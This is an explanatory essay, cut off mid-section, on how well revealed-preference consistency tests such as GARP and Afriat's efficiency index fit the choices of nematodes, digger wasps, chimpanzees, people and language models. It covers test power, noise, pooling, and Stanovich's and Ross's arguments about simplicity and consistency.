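# How well rational-choice consistency models fit the behaviour of simple organisms, people and artificial agents

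## What consistency models claim and how choices are tested against them

Rational-choice theory, in economics and decision theory, treats an agent's choices as maximising a quantity called utility. According to its central theorems, an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it gave every option a number and always chose the available option with the highest number. A consistency model is any model that predicts choices by assuming that the agent meets such conditions.

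Economists developed consistency models to describe consumers. Biologists later applied them to foraging animals, and researchers now apply them to language models. The results have led some researchers to argue that the models fit insects and other simple agents better than they fit people. Simple agents here are organisms or programs with few internal states and a small, largely fixed set of responses. Other researchers deny this difference, or accept it but deny that simplicity explains it. Researchers also disagree about whether artificial agents become more or less consistent as they become more capable. Settling these disputes requires knowing what conditions the models impose and what evidence would show that an agent has violated them.

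In these models, utility summarises choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry traces this reading to the economist Paul Samuelson, whose work in the 1940s, together with the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, moved economic modelling from how people reason to what they choose. A consistency model can therefore be right about a creature that does not reason. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) applies one to an animal with 302 neurons and states that the result neither assumes nor shows that the worm reasons. Defenders of the models usually rely on Milton Friedman's 1953 argument. As Zilhão reconstructs it in *Cognition and Rationality*, a theory should be judged by its predictions, so it is no objection that nobody performs the calculations.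 Critics reply that an explanation of behaviour should identify the process that produces it. Both sides can still agree on how to test the models, because the test needs only a record of choices.

### Preference, utility and menus

An agent weakly prefers A to B if it ranks A at least as high as B. If it also weakly prefers B to A, it is indifferent between them; otherwise its preference for A is strict. Preferences are complete if the agent can compare any two options. They are transitive if the agent prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C.

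Completeness and transitivity are enough for a utility function to represent an agent's preferences over a finite number of options. One such function scores each option by the number of options that the agent ranks no higher than it. A then scores at least as high as B exactly when the agent weakly prefers A to B. Any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. For gambles, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two further axioms under which an agent maximises expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. These are a continuity condition and independence, which requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when the agent mixes both with the same third gamble.

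The independence of irrelevant alternatives is easy to confuse with the independence axiom for gambles, but it concerns menus, the sets of options available at each choice. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) describes the fixed-choice version of the condition as the most important restriction in economic rationality. Under this version, if an agent takes A when B is available, it may take B only when A is unavailable. This leaves aside ties, where an indifferent agent may take either. An agent that picks A from {A, B} and B from {A, B, C} breaks the rule, because adding C reversed its ranking of A and B, though neither had changed. An agent that meets the condition acts as if each option had a menu-independent value, one that stays the same whatever else is on offer. Intransitive choices also break the rule. If an agent takes A over B, B over C and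 C over A, whatever it picks from all three will contradict one of its choices between pairs.

The order of a menu should not matter either, because a set has no order. Berg and Gigerenzer adapt a case from the economist Ariel Rubinstein in which a hurried shopper looks only at the first and last items of a long catalogue and takes the better one. If the catalogue opens with c and closes with b, the shopper takes b, even though a, which is better, is also in the catalogue. If the same items are reordered so that a comes first and c last, the shopper takes a. The rule is quick and may be a good one when the shopper's time is taken into account, but the choices violate the condition.

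Real choosers vary from one occasion to the next, so there is also a probabilistic version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Berg and Gigerenzer call the constant-ratio rule. It requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and B to be the same in every menu that contains both. Suppose a bird takes A from {A, B} two times in three. If a new option C then attracts a quarter of its choices, A must keep a half and B a quarter. The rule is equivalent to giving each option a fixed positive value v and letting the agent choose it with probability

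P(A from menu M) = v(A) / (the sum of v over all options in M).

A weaker condition, regularity, requires only that an added option never raise the probability of choosing one that was already there.

Some sets of menus cannot reveal inconsistent choices. Berg and Gigerenzer give the example of a choice from {a, b, c} followed by one from {c, d, e}, where no two choices can conflict because the menus share only one option. Whether choices count as consistent also depends on how the options are described. Someone who takes an apple over an orange on Monday and an orange over an apple on Tuesday looks inconsistent if the day is ignored, but consistent if Monday's apple and Tuesday's apple are treated as different goods. Experimenters who add such distinctions without limit can make any behaviour consistent, but if they allow none, they will count a taste for variety as an error.

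### Choices from budgets

Budgets give experimenters menus that overlap heavily. An agent with a fixed income faces a price for each good and can buy any bundle it can afford. At observation t, the agent faces the price list p_t and buys the bundle x_t, spending p_t·x_t. If another bundle x_s would have cost no more (p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t), the agent could have bought it instead, so the purchase directly reveals a weak preference for x_t over x_s. If x_s would have cost strictly less, the revealed preference is strict, assuming that more is better, because the agent could have bought x_s and had money left for something extra. A chain of direct revealed preferences, such as x_t over x_r and x_r over x_s, indirectly reveals a preference for x_t over x_s.

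The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, GARP, excludes contradictions among these comparisons:

if the choices reveal x_t over x_s, directly or through a chain, then p_s·x_t ≥ p_s·x_s.

If a consistent agent's choices have ranked bundle A at least as high as bundle B, the agent never buys B when A would have cost less.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this condition is exactly what utility maximisation requires of a finite record of purchases. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, which proposes such theorems as a way to evaluate language models, states the result as the equivalence of three claims. The data satisfy GARP. There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t, one of each for every observation, such that for all s and t

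u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t).

There is also a continuous, increasing, concave utility function that each purchase maximises within its budget. Each u_t is a candidate utility for the bundle observed at t, and λ_t is the extra utility that another unit of money would have brought at that observation. Because the inequalities are linear, a computer can check them quickly.

Without the assumption that more is better, a utility function that gives every bundle the same number would fit any data. With it, GARP captures everything that utility maximisation implies for the observed purchases, and Andrews notes that no further test of the same data could reject utility maximisation for an agent that passes. Passing does not identify the agent's goals, because many different utility functions fit the same finite set of purchases.

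*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) describes two older axioms related to GARP. The weak axiom compares only pairs of purchases, while the strong axiom also covers chains of purchases. Many experiments offer only two goods, and Katzen and colleagues point out that indirect violations then occur only in data that also contain direct ones. A two-good budget experiment therefore provides no separate test of transitivity.

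### A worked example

Katzen and colleagues explain GARP with two budgets. In the first, apples cost 1, oranges cost 2 and the agent has 8 to spend. In the second, apples cost 2, oranges cost 1 and the agent again has 8 to spend. Suppose the agent buys 2 apples and 3 oranges under the first budget, and 3 apples and 2 oranges under the second.

| Bundle | Cost at budget 1 prices | Cost at budget 2 prices |
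|---|---|---|
| 2 apples, 3 oranges (bought from budget 1) | 8 | 7 |
| 3 apples, 2 oranges (bought from budget 2) | 7 | 8 |

On the first occasion the agent could have bought the second bundle and kept 1 unit of money, so it reveals a strict preference for the first bundle. On the second occasion it could have bought the first bundle and kept 1 unit, so it reveals a strict preference for the second, and the two choices together violate GARP. No utility function can fit both choices, because Afriat's inequalities would require u₂ − u₁ ≤ −λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

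The agent has switched towards whichever good was more expensive, but only slightly, so it seems harsh to say only that it failed the test. Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index, measures how serious the failure is. It multiplies every budget by the same factor e, between 0 and 1, before any comparison. A purchase of x_t then reveals a preference over x_s only if p_t·x_s ≤ e·p_t·x_t. Lowering e leaves fewer comparisons that could contradict each other, and the index is the upper limit of the values of e at which no contradictions remain. In the example, the agent spends 8 each time, and the other bundle would have cost 7. For any e above 7/8, both strict comparisons remain. At 7/8, each bundle lies on the edge of the other's reduced budget, so neither comparison is strict and the contradiction disappears. The index is therefore 7/8, or 0.875.

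Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the index in terms of how much the agent could have saved. In this example, there is a well-behaved utility function under which the agent could never have saved materially more than 12.5 per cent of its spending on a purchase while reaching the same utility. Under every well-behaved utility function, it could have saved very nearly that much on at least one purchase. This is a more careful reading than saying that the agent wasted an eighth of its money. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, accepts this wording but rejects talk of waste, because no utility function fits the agent's choices and so there is no fixed level of welfare that it could have bought for less. He gives a case with two purchases and an index of 0.8, which seems to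 suggest a saving of 20 per cent. The consumer could have had the same two bundles for 35 per cent less by buying each at the other's prices.

Andrews notes that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails. This would happen in the example if the second purchase were 8/3 apples and 8/3 oranges, the point where the two budget lines cross. That bundle costs exactly 8 at the first budget's prices, so the first purchase would still reveal a weak preference over it, while the second purchase would still reveal a strict preference over the first. GARP would fail, but shrinking the budgets even slightly would remove the weak comparison, so the index would be 1. Andrews shows that such ties are extremely unlikely when prices are drawn at random from a continuous range, provided the agent spends its whole budget and responds only to the current prices and income.

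### Why passing may mean little

We can also measure how often an agent violates GARP when it has no preferences and picks a point uniformly at random along each budget line.

A choice from the first line would have been cheaper than the second choice at the second budget's prices only if it contains fewer than 8/3 apples, which is true of a third of the line. A choice from the second line would have been cheaper than the first choice at the first budget's prices only if it contains fewer than 8/3 oranges, which is also true of a third of the line. A violation needs both, and the two choices are independent, so its probability is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and eight in nine random choosers would pass.

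The power of the test is the probability that a random chooser fails it, here about 0.11. Using the efficiency index does not make up for such low power. Random choosers who pass score 1, those who fail score 5/6 on average, and the mean over all of them is 0.98. If a laboratory ran this two-budget test on an animal and reported a mean efficiency of 0.98, its result would match what random choice predicts.

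The comparison with random choice is older than most of the experiments. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces it to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers choosing at random along their budget lines, and to Stephen Bronars, who in 1987 measured how often revealed-preference tests would detect such consumers. A test's power, the probability that it detects random choice, depends on how many budgets there are and where they lie. Budget lines that never cross, like menus that share only one option, cannot produce a violation. Katzen and colleagues estimated by simulation that random choices would pass GARP with probability 0.87 on a set of seven budgets (power 0.13) and 0.06 on a set of eleven that covers the space of bundles more evenly (power 0.94).

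A test's power also depends on how random choice is defined. Uniform choice is a crude benchmark, because even a confused consumer is rarely as likely to spend everything on one good as to buy a mixture. Artificial choosers can instead be built by drawing, for each budget, from the choices that real subjects made there. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) ran artificial data of both kinds through its GARP test and found pass rates from 0.23 to 0.68, depending on how it generated the data, so the same experiment could look fairly demanding or rather lenient.

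One correction is to subtract the pass rate of random subjects from that of real subjects. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) uses this difference, called the predictive success index. It runs from −1, when all real subjects fail and all random ones pass, to 1, when all real subjects pass and all random ones fail. In the paper's test of a model of limited attention, 96 per cent of uniformly random subjects passed, as did 88 per cent of random subjects built from observed choices. Even if every real subject had passed, the index would have been 0.04 against the first group and 0.12 against the second.

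In *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) describe a tension between deciding how many violations to tolerate when a test finds some and asking whether the test was hard enough when it finds none. Tolerating violations makes a test easier to pass by luck. If every agent with an index of at least 0.9 passed the two-budget test above, the share of random choosers that fail would drop from 11 per cent to 7. Pass rates for insects and people can therefore be compared only if the two tests were about equally hard to pass by luck.

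### Noise, and who is choosing

An agent with settled preferences may still depart from them because it misjudges a quantity, loses attention, or tries an option to learn about it. GARP does not allow for such departures, so a single one can make an otherwise consistent set of choices violate it.

Setting a threshold on the efficiency index is an easy but crude remedy, because the index depends on the worst contradiction in the record, not on how often contradictions occur. Echenique constructs two consumers, Alice and Bob, who have the same two conflicting tastes. Over ten periods, Alice follows one taste nine times and the other once, while Bob alternates between them. Both score 0.8. An index of 0.8 therefore does not distinguish an occasional lapse from a permanent lack of stable preferences, although these are very different findings about an animal or a program.

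Experimenters learn more by offering each pair of options many times and recording how often each option is chosen. A common test of transitivity then takes the majority choice from each pair and looks for a cycle. But an agent can produce a cycle even if its preferences are transitive at every moment. Suppose an agent's strict ranking changes from one occasion to the next: a third of the time it is A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B. The agent will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, so its majority choices form a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the supposed evidence of intransitivity from human experiments mixes up preferences held at one time with preferences held at different times.

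Shifting rankings still can't explain every pattern of choice. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the frequencies of the three choices can't add up to more than 2. Frequencies of 0.9 each, which add up to 2.7, would rule out every mixture of transitive rankings. Because experiments have a limited number of trials, the observed sum must exceed 2 by more than chance would explain to count as evidence against these mixtures. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* develops statistical tests that keep the individual as the unit of study and treat each of that individual's observations as random.

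An animal whose tastes change can also break the constant-ratio rule while still maximising. Suppose a bird wants seeds on half of its visits and insects on the other half. Given one dish of each, it visits them equally often. If a second, identical dish of insects is added, the bird still goes to the seeds half the time but splits its other visits evenly between the two insect dishes. The ratio of visits to the seeds and the first insect dish has gone from 1:1 to 2:1, although the bird took what it most wanted on every visit. Its choices still satisfy regularity, because adding the dish did not make any existing option more popular. A new option that does make an existing one more popular is therefore stronger evidence against maximising than a change in the ratio.

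Pooling the choices of many individuals can make inconsistent individuals look consistent, or the reverse. If a large crowd with no preferences chooses uniformly at random from the two budget lines described earlier, one member in nine violates GARP. The crowd's average purchase, however, is the midpoint of each line, which is 4 apples and 2 oranges from the first budget and 2 apples and 4 oranges from the second. Each average bundle costs 10 at the other budget's prices, which is more than that budget allows, so the averages do not conflict. Adding more budgets would not reveal the inconsistency, because the midpoint of any budget line spends half the income on each good, as would an agent that maximised the number of apples times the number of oranges.

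Conversely, two consistent agents can have an inconsistent average. For example, one agent might buy 4 oranges from the first budget, and 2.5 apples and 3 oranges from the second. Another might buy 3 apples and 2.5 oranges from the first, and 4 apples from the second. Each agent satisfies GARP. Their average purchases are 1.5 apples and 3.25 oranges from the first budget, and 3.25 apples and 1.5 oranges from the second. Each average bundle costs only 6.25 at the other budget's prices, so the averages violate GARP, with an efficiency index of 0.78.

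A GARP result for a group average describes the average response of a population. Katzen and colleagues' finding is of this kind because each worm faced only one budget and so could not contradict itself. With artificial agents, it can be unclear what counts as one individual. Andrews suggests giving a language model a fixed role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that role, since it is not obvious that answers given in different roles should agree.

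### Three senses of rationality

People often call an agent that passes these tests rational, but the word has several meanings that are easy to confuse. In 2006 the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik separated three that were in use among biologists, economists and psychologists. Economic rationality is consistent choice, as the axioms above describe. Biological rationality is behaviour that maximises fitness, roughly the agent's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. Psychological rationality concerns the process of choosing, and requires the agent to reason soundly from what it believes and wants.

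Berg and Gigerenzer report that Kacelnik and his co-authors describe female ruffs, which are wading birds, that conform to the constant-ratio rule and are worse off for it. Under the usual reading of that rule, the birds are economically rational but not biologically rational. The case doesn't show whether they reason. Consistent behaviour can be harmful because the axioms place almost no restriction on what an agent pursues. Berg and Gigerenzer observe that economists have found ways to represent addiction and even suicide as consistent choice.

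Some of the disagreement about insects and people comes from switching between these meanings. Zilhão argues that the opposing camps in the debate over human rationality all appeal to evolution but reach contradictory conclusions because they use "rationality" in different senses without noticing. A claim that simple animals are "more rational" than people might mean that their choices show fewer reversals or that their behaviour serves their reproduction better. Experiments on menus or budgets measure only the first. Researchers also disagree about whether behaviour that serves reproduction better must be more consistent. Katzen and colleagues treat the three kinds of rationality as independent, whereas Kacelnik defines biological rationality, as quoted by Berg and Gigerenzer, as "consistent fitness maximization", which includes consistency.

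## The case that simple agents fit consistency models best

The claim that simple agents fit consistency models best concerns only economic rationality in Kacelnik's sense. Its defenders have to show that a simple agent gives up very little to be consistent, and that something about human beings makes them give up much more. A short proof establishes the first point.

### One value per option

Suppose an agent gives each option x a number v(x) that does not depend on the rest of the menu, and always takes the available option with the highest number. Suppose also that no two options have the same number.

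If the agent takes A over B and B over C, then v(A) > v(B) and v(B) > v(C). Therefore v(A) > v(C), so the agent takes A over C, and its choices are transitive.

Now suppose the agent takes A from a menu that also contains B. Again v(A) > v(B), so the agent cannot take B from another menu that contains A, because that would require v(B) > v(A). Adding C to the menu can make the agent take C, but it cannot make it switch from A to B. The agent therefore satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

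A similar argument applies to choices from budgets, provided the agent gives larger bundles higher values. A GARP violation is a chain of revealed preferences that starts and ends at the same bundle and includes at least one strict preference. The value of that bundle would have to be higher than itself, which is impossible.

The proof does not assume that the chooser is intelligent. An animal would choose consistently if each kind of food triggered an approach response of a fixed strength and the strongest response always won. Those strengths would be the values in the model. The animal would not need to remember its earlier choices, look ahead, or check one choice against another.

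Giving each option a single value is also simpler than having a separate response for every pair of options. With ten options, an agent needs ten values rather than 45 responses, and its choices can never form a cycle. If the separate responses were each settled by a coin toss, cycles would be likely. With three options, two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles, so the agent has a one in four chance of being intransitive. With ten options, there are about 35 trillion patterns, and only 3.6 million of them, one for each way of ranking the options, contain no cycle. The chance of avoiding a cycle is then about one in ten million. Evolution could therefore have produced consistent animals by favouring the simpler design, without favouring consistency as such.

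The proof assumes, however, that the strength of a response depends only on the option that triggers it and stays the same from one choice to the next. If a response to one smell weakens when a stronger smell is present, the animal no longer has menu-independent values. Fixed responses alone are not enough, because an animal with a fixed response to each pair of foods could choose A over B, B over C and C over A every time. Whether real insects meet these conditions is an empirical question, and some animals have violated them in experiments.

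### Stanovich on human complexity

Many experiments had found people violating the axioms of rational choice, whereas the animal studies that the psychologist Keith Stanovich reviewed in 2013 suggested that other species largely satisfy them. Stanovich explained this apparent paradox by arguing that the axioms are easier to follow when an organism's cognitive architecture is simpler, and that consistency is not an intellectual achievement. He had expressed a similar view in his 2004 book *The Robot's Rebellion*, which has a section titled "Why Rats, Pigeons, and Chimps Are More Rational than Humans".

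Stanovich, in Zilhão's summary, holds that consistency models describe non-human animals. He was answering critics who had often objected that only a creature with godlike computing power could choose as the models require. As Zilhão sets out the argument, behaviour that serves fitness is found throughout nature. Other animals have simple minds and live in simple worlds, so in them this behaviour is easily consistent as well. Consistency is hard for people because their minds and worlds are complex. Human complexity must therefore break the link between fitness and consistency.

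This argument uses what John Stuart Mill called the method of difference, which looks for the one respect in which two cases differ and treats it as the cause. The argument is weak if people and other animals differ in other relevant ways, and Zilhão himself later rejects it. Stanovich's case is stronger than this outline suggests, because he names three ways complexity could make choices inconsistent.

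One of them, which he calls contextual complexity, is that people take account of features of a situation that a simpler animal would not notice. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest who is offered the last apple in a bowl politely takes nothing, but takes an apple if the bowl holds two. The second apple reverses the guest's choice between an apple and nothing, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. An animal that responds only to the apple would behave the same way both times.

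The guest becomes consistent if we count taking the last apple as a different option from taking one of two, just as we could count Monday's apple as a different good from Tuesday's. But anyone who draws that distinction accepts much of Stanovich's point. An experimenter can list the few features of a dish of food that matter to a simple animal, but the list for a person would include manners, the host's feelings, what the other guests did and many other things, and no one knows in advance where it should end.

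Symbolic complexity means that people value an action for what it stands for as well as for what it brings about. Suppose you would rather help a neighbour move house for nothing than stay at home. If the neighbour offered to hire you for £5, you would rather stay at home, because the offer would turn a favour into a badly paid job. But if you were going to help anyway, you would rather take a £5 thank-you than help for nothing. These preferences form a cycle because you see the £5 as an insult when it is a wage and as a small kindness when it is a thank-you.

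The remaining source is what Stanovich calls the strong evaluator struggle. A strong evaluator, a term from the philosopher Charles Taylor, is someone who judges their own desires. Stanovich's example is a smoker. Write S for smoking, ∼S for not smoking, and "pref" for "is preferred to". The smoker's ordinary, first-order preference is

S pref ∼S.

The smoker also wishes that this preference were different, which is a second-order preference:

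(∼S pref S) pref (S pref ∼S).

On reflection, the smoker may also endorse that wish. This gives a third-order preference:

[(∼S pref S) pref (S pref ∼S)] pref [S pref ∼S].

The hierarchy of preferences has no logical limit, although Stanovich thinks most people can reach only about three levels in matters that don't involve other people. An animal with only first-order preferences can't have a conflict between levels.

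A conflict of this kind makes choices inconsistent only when the higher-order judgement wins some of the time, as when a smoker throws away a full packet at night and buys another in the morning. A smoker who regrets every cigarette but always takes the next one is as predictable as any insect. Stanovich suggests that third-order approval adds to the pressure to act, for example by joining a programme to quit smoking or avoiding smoky places. These measures are also hard to fit into the simple model, because an agent that always takes the option with the highest fixed value gains nothing by removing an option from a future menu, since it can leave that option alone. Someone who makes an effort to avoid cigarettes expects to choose differently when they are within reach.

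Stanovich notes that if reflection disturbs consistency, people who rely on fast, automatic judgement may choose more consistently than people who mix it with deliberate thought. Experimenters can test this, and a positive result would be better evidence for his account than a comparison between species, because the two groups of people are otherwise alike.

He does not attribute all human irrationality to complexity. Big Questions Online's *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?* describes two ordinary causes that he also accepts. People use mental shortcuts that take little effort, and many never learn the rules of probability and scientific reasoning that good decisions need. Some human violations of the axioms may therefore come from too little thinking, which makes it harder to tell how many come from the three sources above.

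### Ross on what an agent is

The philosopher and economist Don Ross also thinks that insects fit consistency models better than people do, but his argument begins with the meaning of "agent". Ross (2006), in *The economic and evolutionary basis of selves*, argues that modern economic theory contains no claim about who or what agents are. On this view, an agent is anything whose behaviour fits a small set of consistency axioms well, for as long as it fits. A firm, a household or a country can be an agent, and a person whose preferences change becomes a new agent.

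The founders of the theory, nineteenth-century economists such as William Stanley Jevons, had in mind a human being who ranked goods by the satisfaction they gave. Economists of the 1930s and 1940s removed the feelings and kept only the ranking. But most of them, as Ross explains in *The Economic Agent*, still assumed that each organism corresponds to one agent, and he thinks economists should now drop this assumption too. On his view, an agent is only a point of reference to which a theorist attaches a utility function. He compares it with income, which economists define as the most that someone could have spent in a year without ending it poorer. Income in this sense is a theoretical concept, and no one gives up the theory because income differs from the salary on a payslip. Likewise, evidence that people violate the axioms shows that a person is not one economic agent, but it does not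 refute the theory of agents.

Ross holds that an insect corresponds fairly neatly to a single agent. One utility function can describe it throughout its life, because its preferences never appear to reverse. A person fits any particular utility function only for a time, like a country whose policies change with its governments. Ross treats the insect as the standard case that economists should understand before they extend the theory to people.

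According to Davis (2007), in *Review of Economic Theory and Cognitive Science by Don Ross*, Ross thinks that insects fit consistency models because their behaviour is hard-wired. He thinks social animals have to solve complicated coordination problems, and that a stable utility function describes them less well as their social lives become more complex. Stanovich puts more weight on the complexity of the individual mind. An intelligent but mostly solitary animal, such as an octopus, could help to distinguish between the two explanations. It should choose fairly consistently if inconsistency comes from social life, and less consistently if a complex mind is enough to cause it.

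Ross has made his conclusion partly true by definition. If an agent is whatever behaves consistently, no experiment could find an inconsistent agent. But his claim about insects is empirical, because a biologist could find that an insect's preferences reverse, and Ross would then have to treat the insect as he treats people.

Ross also considers the objection that requiring consistency is arbitrary. He replies that economists can handle limited contradictions, but that if a system's behaviour is contradictory throughout, we have no evidence that it pursues any goals. He thinks we tend to resist this conclusion about people only because we assume that each human body contains one agent.

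### How Ross applies economics to people

Since a whole person is not a stable agent, Ross looks for agents inside the person. Davis identifies two models for this. The neuroscientist Paul Glimcher analyses choice in terms of brain modules. The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes short-range and long-range interests that bargain like political factions trading votes.

The smoker shows how such bargaining could work. Every evening, the most attractive outcome is to smoke tonight and quit tomorrow. If the short-range interest wins every time, the smoker ends up worse off than if it had always lost. This has the structure of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. A long-range interest in health can prevail if enough short-range interests cooperate, for instance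 because smoking tonight would make tomorrow's cigarette harder to refuse. On Ross's account, a person is a coalition of compatible long-range interests that has won over enough short-range ones to stay in control.

Other people help to hold the coalition together. Ross describes a self as a kind of story that makes an individual more predictable, to others and to themselves. We expect our friends to act in character and may penalise them when they do not, so each of us has a reason to act consistently with the story. Economists can then apply the theory both to bargaining within a person and to dealings between people, while recognising that each affects the other. They cannot assume, however, that a person keeps the same set of preferences for life.

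Davis accepts that economists have not explained what unifies a person, but doubts that Ross has found the agents he needs. One of Ross's reasons for requiring consistency is the money pump. A trader with cyclical preferences will pay a little to swap C for B, B for A, and A for C, and can be taken through the same swaps repeatedly until the money runs out. Ross argues that such a trader would disappear from the market. Davis replies that something can act as an agent for a long time while following principles that will eventually destroy it.

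The inner agents are a more serious difficulty. We can identify an individual insect by its genes. It is much less clear how to identify a brain module, since functions can move between brain areas and change as they move, or how to tell one short-range interest from the next. Calling these things agents because they have utility functions assumes what Ross needs to show. Davis also asks why they should have stable preferences. If dealing with other people unsettles a person's preferences, then bargaining within the person should unsettle the preferences of the inner agents. This objection weakens Ross's economics of people more than his claim about insects, which does not depend on people containing consistent inner agents.

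### Chimpanzees in the ultimatum game

Stanovich's comparison draws partly on a finding from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a reward with a responder. Both receive their shares if the responder accepts, and otherwise neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about their own share would accept anything above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer very little. Human responders often refuse low offers as unfair, and most human proposers anticipate this and offer more.

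In 2007, Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello reported on a version of the ultimatum game adapted for chimpanzees. According to Zilhão, proposers almost always made selfish offers, and responders almost always accepted any offer above zero. Standard economic theory predicts this behaviour for purely self-interested players, but people generally do not play this way.

But people can be consistent without being self-interested. Suppose a proposer is dividing ten coins, and the responder values an offer by taking the number of coins they would receive and subtracting half of the amount by which the proposer would be ahead. This is a simplified version of a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. An offer of two coins leaves the proposer six ahead, so it is worth 2 − 3 = −1, and the responder refuses because refusing is worth 0. An offer of three is worth 3 − 2 = 1,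 so the responder accepts. This person gives up money to avoid an unfair division, but still satisfies every condition in the proof above because they attach one fixed value to each outcome. People who give money away can pass GARP for the same reason.

The ordinary game can hardly detect inconsistency. The responder always chooses between an offer and nothing for either player. If each offer comes up once, any pattern of answers fits a ranking that puts the accepted offers above nothing and the refused ones below it, so even a responder who tossed a coin each time would pass. The chimpanzees' and humans' choices are both consistent, and the difference between them concerns what the players want.

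To look for inconsistency, experimenters would have to repeat the same offer under different conditions. A responder might accept two coins when the proposer had no better offer to make, but refuse two coins when the proposer could have offered five. The responder has the same options in both cases but chooses differently. That would be a clear example of Stanovich's contextual complexity, and a chimpanzee that ignored the proposer's other options would be more consistent by this measure.

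Stanovich also draws on a 2006 experiment by Daria Knoch and colleagues, in which volunteers accepted more of the low offers after magnetic stimulation disrupted part of their right prefrontal cortex. He concludes that this part of the brain normally holds back the self-interested response so that a person can act on a goal of fairness. This would support his view that people have extra mental machinery that interferes with simpler motives. It doesn't show that the machinery makes choices inconsistent, because someone who reliably acts on a goal of fairness is as consistent as someone who reliably takes the money.

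### The digger wasp

The best-known example of fixed responses in an insect is an anecdote about a digger wasp. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside alone, then comes out and pulls it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, the wasp did this forty times in a row without ever pulling the cricket straight in.

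If the story were accurate, it would support the case for simple agents but also show its limits, because a stereotyped response can score well for consistency without doing the animal any good. The wasp faces the same situation forty times and does the same thing each time, so her choices are perfectly consistent, but her young get no food. A second wasp that inspected the burrow four times and then pulled the cricket straight in would have provisioned her nest. An experimenter who took no account of learning would still record her choices as inconsistent, because she acted differently in what looks like the same situation.

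The story is inaccurate as a general account of digger wasps. In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traces it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879, and follows later attempts to repeat it by George and Elizabeth Peckham, Baerends, Teschner and Brockmann.

| Researcher | Wasps | Result of moving the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Yellow-winged *Sphex*, several colonies | One wasp repeated her visit 40 times; in another colony, some wasps broke off after two or three trials |
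| Peckhams, 1900 | One *Sphex ichneumonea* | Pulled the prey straight in after four repeats on the first day and seven on the last |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats before the wasp changed her behaviour |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times; 10 broke off; 9 gave up or did not finish |

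Fabre reported the wasps that broke off, but treated them as exceptions. Wooldridge's probable source, a 1931 work for general readers by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, described the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph as Fabre's forty trials. Wooldridge left out both that result and Fabre's name. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made his version famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for this kind of mindless routine. Keijzer found the story repeated as fact in many later works on the mind.

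He also collects reasons to think the repeated visit is useful. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow, so they must go in before they can pull the prey in after them. Parasites may be about, which would make another inspection worthwhile. Brockmann thought the routine was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that can get stuck in the entrance. The routine may be a good rule where few crickets move by themselves, even if it looks pointless when an experimenter moves them. Wasps can also adapt when prey does move. Teschner watched one wasp on a sandy slope lose her caterpillar six times as it slid away from the nest. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, held it in place with her legs while she turned, and got it in.

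These findings weaken the case for using insects as the standard simple agent, but they do not affect the proof. Wasps of the same species differed in how long they persisted, and many changed their behaviour after a few trials. Baerends also found that a wasp can look after several nests at once. The wasp inspects each nest, and what she finds affects how many caterpillars she brings for the rest of that day and even the next. An experimenter who did not know the state of the nests would see the same wasp bring many caterpillars on one day and few on another, and could easily conclude that her preferences were unstable when she was acting on her memory of the nests.

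## The case that simplicity does not explain consistency

An agent that gives each option one fixed value will choose consistently, however simple it is. Critics of Stanovich and Ross doubt that this is why insects and other simple animals sometimes fit consistency models. Some argue that natural selection has no general tendency to produce consistent choice. Others point out that limited means can produce orderly behaviour in agents with no preferences. Another worry is that researchers can make any animal fit the models by describing its options in a convenient way.

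### Zilhão's objection to Stanovich

Stanovich's argument, as Zilhão reconstructs it, concludes that human complexity breaks a connection between biological and economic rationality that holds elsewhere in nature. This conclusion assumes that an animal that maximises its fitness must choose consistently unless something interferes, and Zilhão attacks that assumption. Some of Stanovich's opponents rely on nearly the same assumption. They argue that people must be consistent because natural creatures maximise fitness and, in cognitively sophisticated creatures, maximising fitness brings consistency with it. If the assumption is false, both arguments fail.

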